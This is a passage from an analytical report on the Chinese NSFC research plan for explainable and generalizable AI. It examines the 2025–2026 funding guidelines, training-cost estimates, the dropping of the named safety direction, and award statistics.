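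*Structural materials.* NSFC wanted teams to find formulas that connect a metal's composition, processing and internal structure with its properties. They were to use symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. A formula of this kind that has been in textbooks for decades relates strength to grain size. The strength of many metals rises in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the size of their crystal grains. Teams also had to develop two or three types of high-performance metal and test them in engineering trials. A formula with a clear physical meaning fits the Plan's original idea of combining rules with learning better than anything in the other two integration directions.

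*An operating system that evolves with its models and surroundings.* NSFC wanted an operating system that adapts jointly with AI models and the physical environment. Joint adaptation had to improve overall performance by at least 50% compared with adapting each part separately. The system also had to support at least five types of hardware and devices, and use them at least 30% more efficiently than if it handled each type separately. But NSFC does not define "overall performance" or say how good the separate versions must be, so a team could make the percentage targets easier to meet by choosing a weak comparison. The direction's link to explainability is also hard to see.

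### What the 7-billion-parameter target would cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The rest of the estimate depends on the speed and price of the processors.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 7×10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2×10²² | Standard approximation |
| Speed of one Nvidia A100 processor | about 1.5×10¹⁴ operations per second | Touvron and colleagues: 380 tokens per second with 65 billion parameters |
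| Processor time | about 78,000 hours | Operations divided by speed |
| Rental price | 10 yuan per hour | Assumption |
| Cost of one training run | about 780,000 yuan | Hours times price |

One run would therefore use 7 to 10% of an integration grant. With 256 processors it would take about 13 days.

The processor time is plausible. According to *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took over 184,000 A100-hours. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so each trillion took about 92,000 hours. But the assumed speed is optimistic for a new design. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts Meta's run at 49% of the processor's theoretical peak, after a lot of tuning. At half that speed, the cost would double. The price is the weakest assumption, particularly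 because the United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since 2022.

A project would need more than one run, because the team would probably also train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same data to show that separate memory helps, and some attempts would fail. Five full runs would cost about 3.9 million yuan, or a third to a half of the grant, leaving the rest for staff and data. The target was therefore affordable with this grant, but a cultivation grant of 400,000 yuan would not have covered one run.

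It was also well behind the state of the art. Touvron and colleagues had trained a model of almost exactly this size on 1 trillion tokens two years before the call. A successful project would show that the new design works at a useful scale, but its model would not compete with the largest models of the time.

### The end of the named safety direction

After "safe and reliable" AI in 2022 and privacy in 2023, NSFC called the 2024 cultivation direction "AI safety problems" (人工智能的安全性问题). Most of the description concerns security, including private training, adversarial examples and backdoors. Data poisoning also returned. The main addition was methods to evaluate and rate the fairness and reliability of data and models, explicitly including large models. This was the closest the Plan had come to testing large models for harmful behaviour, but NSFC capped funding at 800,000 yuan per team.

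No direction in the 2025 guideline has safety in its title, and the descriptions do not mention privacy, fairness, backdoors or adversarial examples. Some related work could still be funded, since the theory direction covers the detection of data unlike the training data, which was part of the safety direction in 2022, and the direction on logic and deep learning aims at more reliable AI systems. CSET did not translate the 2024 guideline, so readers who rely on its translations cannot see that NSFC had broadened the safety direction before dropping it.

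NSFC was also funding safety research outside the research plan. In January 2024, its Department of Information Sciences took applications for a call on generative AI. NSFC planned to fund six one-year projects of 500,000 yuan each, and one of the six directions was aligning large models with human values and safety requirements.

A larger special call, "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence", followed from the same department, which dates the notice 15 November 2024. NSFC planned 10 to 15 two-year projects, averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each and 35 million in total. Three of the 12 directions come under "AI governance and safety":

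- evaluating the risks of AI agents, alone and in groups, and their interaction with people;
- making models inherently safe and controllable, including by reverse-engineering their neurons and by detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour;
- identifying AI-generated content and aligning models with ethical values, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The work on neurons is closer to what AI safety researchers call interpretability than anything in the Plan's safety directions is. English readers could easily miss these topics because NYU Shanghai's *NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024) lists them under a heading about manufacturing, apparently by mistake.

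If NSFC divided the 35 million yuan evenly among the 12 directions, the three on safety would receive almost 9 million. An even split of the Plan's 2024 cultivation money would have given its safety direction less than 2 million. NSFC did not promise an even split in either call, but it clearly offered safety researchers larger grants in the special call.

NSFC may have moved safety out of the Plan because the special call now covered it, as the 2025 guideline appeared ten weeks after the notice of the special call. But NSFC does not mention the Plan in the special call or the special call in the Plan's guideline, and different departments ran the two. Searches found no other document that connects them.

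There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. The January 2024 call already covered alignment, yet NSFC included a safety direction in the Plan that spring. The special call also replaces only part of that direction, since it leaves out privacy-preserving training and does not name data poisoning or backdoors. Safety was only one of several subjects that disappeared when NSFC cut the cultivation list from eleven directions to five, so the need for a shorter list may be enough to explain its removal.

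## The 2026 guideline and the projects funded so far

In *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, NSFC stopped offering cultivation projects and reduced its other grants. It planned to fund about five key support projects at about 2 million yuan each and about four integration projects at 3 to 5 million yuan each. All projects last three years, and NSFC accepted applications from 1 to 20 March. The planned grants total 22 to 30 million yuan, about half as much as in 2025.

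The key support grants shrank mainly because they are a year shorter. They pay about 670,000 yuan a year, compared with 750,000 before. The integration grants fell from 2–3 million yuan a year to 1–1.7 million. NSFC did not make similar cuts across all its programs. NYU Shanghai lists the funding for four other Major Research Plans with calls at the same time, and all four still offered cultivation projects and four-year key support grants of about 2.8 million yuan. One also planned an integration project of about 15 million yuan.

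### Seven key support directions

| Key support direction | Targets |
|---|---|
| Networks with built-in geometric symmetry | At least 3 existing building blocks adapted; tests in at least 3 kinds of application |
| Agent-run data processing | At least 5 types of data, 200 processing operations and 5 fields of training data for agents; 97% pipeline success; tests on at least 3 scientific tasks |
| Generative models that obey physical laws | No numbers |
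| Imaging at extreme scales | Tests on at least 3 imaging tasks |
| Quantum many-body computation | No numbers |
| Stellarator design | Open database of at least 100,000 designs |
| Biological parts for extreme conditions | At least 10 billion sequences, 1 billion of them from extreme environments; 5 billion environment labels; 3 parts validated with at most 100 experimental samples |

*Symmetry.* A network f has a symmetry built in if a change g to its input, such as a rotation, changes its output in the matching way: f(g·x) = g·f(x). For example, rotating a scan should rotate the tumour outline that the network produces. An ordinary network has to learn this from rotated examples. One way to build it in is to apply each pattern detector in several orientations with the same weights, so the network needs to learn each pattern only once. This reduces the need for data, which was one of the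 Plan's original aims, but the symmetry has to suit the task, because a network that treats all rotations alike cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

NSFC wants researchers to adapt blocks such as the transformer and Mamba, a state-space model. An outsider can check the new networks' symmetry by rotating inputs and comparing outputs. The networks must also perform "significantly" better than the originals at a similar size, but NSFC sets no threshold.

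*Data processing.* AI agents would collect, clean and mix training data for other models. The 97% target is demanding for long pipelines. If all 20 steps of a pipeline must work, each has to succeed about 99.85% of the time. However, the target apparently measures whether the pipeline runs, so a pipeline could meet it and still produce poor data.

*Physical laws and imaging.* A generative model can produce a convincing picture of a flowing liquid in which some of the liquid has vanished. Researchers often make such errors rarer by penalizing them during training. NSFC wants the model to satisfy physical laws strictly, for example by correcting each generation step so that the total mass stays the same. Similarly, a model that sharpens a blurred image may add plausible details that are not in the object, so NSFC asks teams to quantify uncertainty as well as improve resolution. Its imaging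 examples are three-dimensional measurement of advanced computer chips, imaging deep inside living tissue, and astronomy.

*Quantum many-body computation.* The energy of an approximate wave function ψ is ⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩/⟨ψ|ψ⟩, where H is the system's energy operator. This energy can never be lower than the system's true lowest energy, so researchers can train a network by minimizing it, without examples of correct answers. When two calculations are accurate, the lower result is closer to the true value. NSFC also wants calculations of excited states, finite temperatures and changes over time, where the comparison is less simple, and it wants results that experiments can confirm.

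*Stellarators.* A stellarator is a fusion device that confines plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The field must twist as it goes around the ring, or the plasma drifts into the wall. In a tokamak, the more common design, much of the twist comes from a strong electric current in the plasma, which can become unstable and suddenly end the reaction. In a stellarator, the twist comes mostly from the shape of the external coils. A stellarator can therefore run continuously, but it is hard to design because a field shape that confines the plasma well may leave it unstable or need coils that nobody can build.

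NSFC wants a generative model to propose starting designs and a second network to estimate their performance quickly. Anyone could check the database by downloading it and recomputing a sample of its 100,000 entries. The number of entries is weaker evidence of the database's value, because a program can generate thousands of near-copies of one design.

*Biological parts*, which were also on the 2025 list, include enzymes that must survive heat, pressure, acid or alkali in a factory. Teams have at most 100 experimental samples, so NSFC wants them to use active learning, in which the model selects the experiments likely to be most informative. A laboratory could verify the three finished parts, but NSFC does not say what temperature or acidity they must withstand.

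### Four integration directions

| Integration direction | Easier for an outsider to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training dynamics of deep networks | Models of at least 1 billion parameters; at least 30 billion training tokens; at least 3 optimization algorithms | Explanations of the dynamics; "performance advantage" over the transformer |
| Physically consistent world model | About 10 billion parameters; at least 180 seconds of continuous generation | At most 5% violations of physical constraints; at least 85% task success |
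| Pathology model | At least 30 billion parameters; validation at no fewer than 100 medical institutions | Data from at least 100 centres and 500,000 patients; diagnostic value |
| Aero-engine design system | At least 10 billion parameters; at least 3 engine prototypes | "High performance"; the AI's contribution to the engines |

Even the easier checks depend on the team releasing its models or letting outsiders see its engines, and the guideline does not clearly require either.

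### The training dynamics of deep networks

Deep learning theory had been a subject for cultivation projects since 2022. In 2026 NSFC made it an integration direction, with four tasks.

The first is to explain why scaling laws arise and where they stop holding, and to use the explanation to derive rules for choosing a model's settings. NSFC names the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. These settings interact. For example, a common version of Adam multiplies the weights at each step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update loses most of its influence after about 33,000 steps, and halving the learning rate doubles that time. Developers find good combinations largely by trial and error, so reliable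 rules would save money. An outsider could test the rules on a new model.

The second task is to explain other events in training, including loss spikes and a network's tendency to memorize or reason. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University papers on Adam and condensation cover both. NSFC wants the explanations tested on models with at least 1 billion parameters. They are hard to judge because several can fit the same curve. A good test would be to predict the result of a training run before starting it, but NSFC does not ask for that.

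Third, teams must explain why at least three widely used optimization algorithms converge at different speeds. Finally, they must use the theory to design a new architecture and train it on at least 30 billion tokens of real data.

A team could afford hundreds of these runs, which is useful because the surest way to learn what a setting does is to change it and train again. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. At the processor speed and price used in the estimate for the 2025 memory model, that takes about 330 processor-hours and costs about 3,300 yuan.

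The new architecture must outperform an ordinary transformer, but NSFC does not say on which tests or by how much. A team could also choose a weak baseline, as it could for the 2025 operating system.

### A world model that obeys physics

A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. A robot can use a good world model to test several plans and carry out the best one, instead of learning from real collisions. NSFC is asking for an interactive video model, which generates what a camera would show after each action. The model must handle scenes with several agents and viewpoints, and represent collisions, movement and flow explicitly.

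Length makes this difficult because the model builds later frames on earlier ones, so small errors can accumulate over the 4,320 frames in 180 seconds of video at 24 frames per second. An outsider can easily time the video, but the figure means little without a standard set of scenes, since a model could generate three minutes of a nearly empty room without much trouble.

The 5% limit on violations of physical constraints is even less certain, because NSFC does not say 5% of what. If it means 5% of one-second segments, and violations occur independently, the chance that a three-minute video has none is 0.95^180, or about 1 in 10,000. If it means 5% of whole videos, then under the same assumption the model may violate the constraints in only about 0.03% of segments, which is some 175 times stricter. Energy conservation is also hard to judge from video alone, which does not show how heavy an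 object is or how much heat friction produces. A fair test would probably need simulated scenes with known physics. NSFC asks the team to build the benchmark for physical consistency itself, so the team would design the test for its own model.

The last step is to connect the model to a robot or other physical agent and test them together on at least three kinds of task, such as object handling, navigation and cooperation between agents. The required success rate is 85%, but how difficult that is to reach depends on how hard the tasks are.

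The word 安全 (safety or security) appears only twice in the 2026 guideline, both times in this direction. NSFC lists "safe decision-making" among the model's purposes, and later asks for research on estimating uncertainty, planning under risk constraints and mechanisms for safe decisions. It also wants the system to cope with rare events and changed conditions, and to recover from failures.

An agent planning under a risk constraint chooses the plan with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated probability of harm is below a set limit. The estimate comes from the world model and is unreliable when accidents are rare. If a plan causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, 200 simulated attempts will show no accident about 82% of the time, even with a perfect model. An imperfect model may leave out the accident entirely. So it makes sense for NSFC to group rare events and uncertainty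 with safe planning in one research direction.

None of this safety work has a numerical target of its own. Under the success rate, a robot that stops when it is unsure counts as a failure, just like one that breaks something. The safety work concerns the physical consequences of an agent's actions, so it does not replace the research on privacy, backdoors and attacks that NSFC had dropped from the Plan.

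### A pathology model and three engines

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and increasingly scan. NSFC wants one large model that covers all diseases and combines these scans with molecular tests and written reports. It requires data from 100 centres, which makes sense because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently.

A slide image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels contains about 150,000 squares of 256 by 256 pixels. NSFC requires a model that can process a context on the order of ten thousand items, enough for about one slide at a quarter of that resolution. It also asks for methods to encode much longer contexts, presumably because a few abnormal cells may be invisible at low resolution. NSFC also wants the model to make decisions during scanning, so that it could direct the scanner to suspicious areas. This could save time, but a tumour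 in a skipped area might go unnoticed.

The direction sets numerical targets, but none for accuracy. NSFC wants validation at at least 100 medical institutions but does not say that they must be different from those that supplied the training data. If they are the same, the test will show little about how the model performs at a new hospital. NSFC also sets no minimum number of patients per centre, so a few large hospitals could supply most of the 500,000 patients.

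Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens would cost about 3.3 million yuan on the earlier assumptions, more than the smallest integration grant. NSFC does not require training from scratch, so a team would probably adapt an existing model. It would then have to compress the model for use in hospitals. Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the storage needed for the parameters from 60 gigabytes to 15.

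The aero-engine direction goes furthest beyond basic research. In 2022, NSFC wanted better simulations of combustion (*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*). In 2026, it wanted a model that combines physics, engineering data and calculation tools, and a system of agents that uses the model to take an engine from design through analysis to manufacture. The agents would generate a shape, test it in simulation and revise it automatically. The team must then build at least three high-performance prototypes with different levels of thrust and carry out pilot tests in real engineering programmes.

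A working engine is the most tangible deliverable in the call, but NSFC sets no minimum thrust, efficiency or lifetime, and a small drone engine is much easier to develop than an airliner engine. To show that the AI helped, the team would also need to compare the time, cost or performance with those of conventional design. The funding is at most 5 million yuan for the models, agents and prototypes together, so the winning team presumably needs an existing engine programme to pay for much of the hardware.

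### What is known about the awards

Only the 2023 round has detailed figures. NSFC's review of that year also lets readers compare this plan with the four other Major Research Plans that the same department opened.

| Major Research Plan, 2023 round | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable and generalizable AI | 318 | 40 | 12.6% | 1.04 million yuan |
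| High-efficiency flight | 127 | 23 | 18.1% | 1.47 million yuan |
| New battery systems | 246 | 36 | 14.6% | 1.21 million yuan |
| Integrated chips | 106 | 29 | 27.4% | 1.59 million yuan |
| Digital decoding of immunity | 279 | 28 | 10.0% | 1.43 million yuan |

The AI Plan made the most awards (40) and the smallest on average, because 34 of them were cultivation projects. Competition was stronger than in most other plans, though applicants to the immunity plan were even less likely to be funded.

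Across its grant types, the department used written reviews followed by panel meetings. To prevent lobbying by applicants, it collected panel members' phones and did not tell them in advance which room they would sit in. NSFC does not name the winners in the review or match awards to directions, so these figures do not show whether the 2023 privacy direction received any money.

Searches found no comparable figures for 2022 or 2024, and identifying individual projects and their papers would take a fuller search of university announcements and paper acknowledgements. Some of the research should be finished, since the cultivation grants from the 2022 call ended in December 2025. The key support grants from the 2022 call and the cultivation grants from the 2023 call end on 31 December 2026.

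### The prospects for a 2027 call

Searches had found no 2027 guideline by early December 2026. This is expected, since NSFC published the 2025 guideline in late January and NYU Shanghai announced the 2026 call on 30 January.

In *关于征集2027年度交叉科学部重大类型项目立项建议的通告* (2026), the NSFC department that runs the Plan asked scientists to propose new Major Research Plans by 31 August 2026. Each would have a budget of 200 million yuan and run from 2028 to 2035. Although its title mentions 2027, the notice is not a new call for projects under the existing Plan.

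These terms may explain the small grants of 2026. The Plan's five calls add up to about 184 to 214 million yuan, counting the actual awards for 2023 and the planned sums for the other years. An eight-year term starting with the first call in 2022 would end in 2029, when the latest grants expire. If NSFC gave this Plan the same budget and length as it now offers new ones, the money would be almost gone, and three-year grants from a 2027 call would end a year after the Plan does. This is a guess, and the match could be a coincidence.
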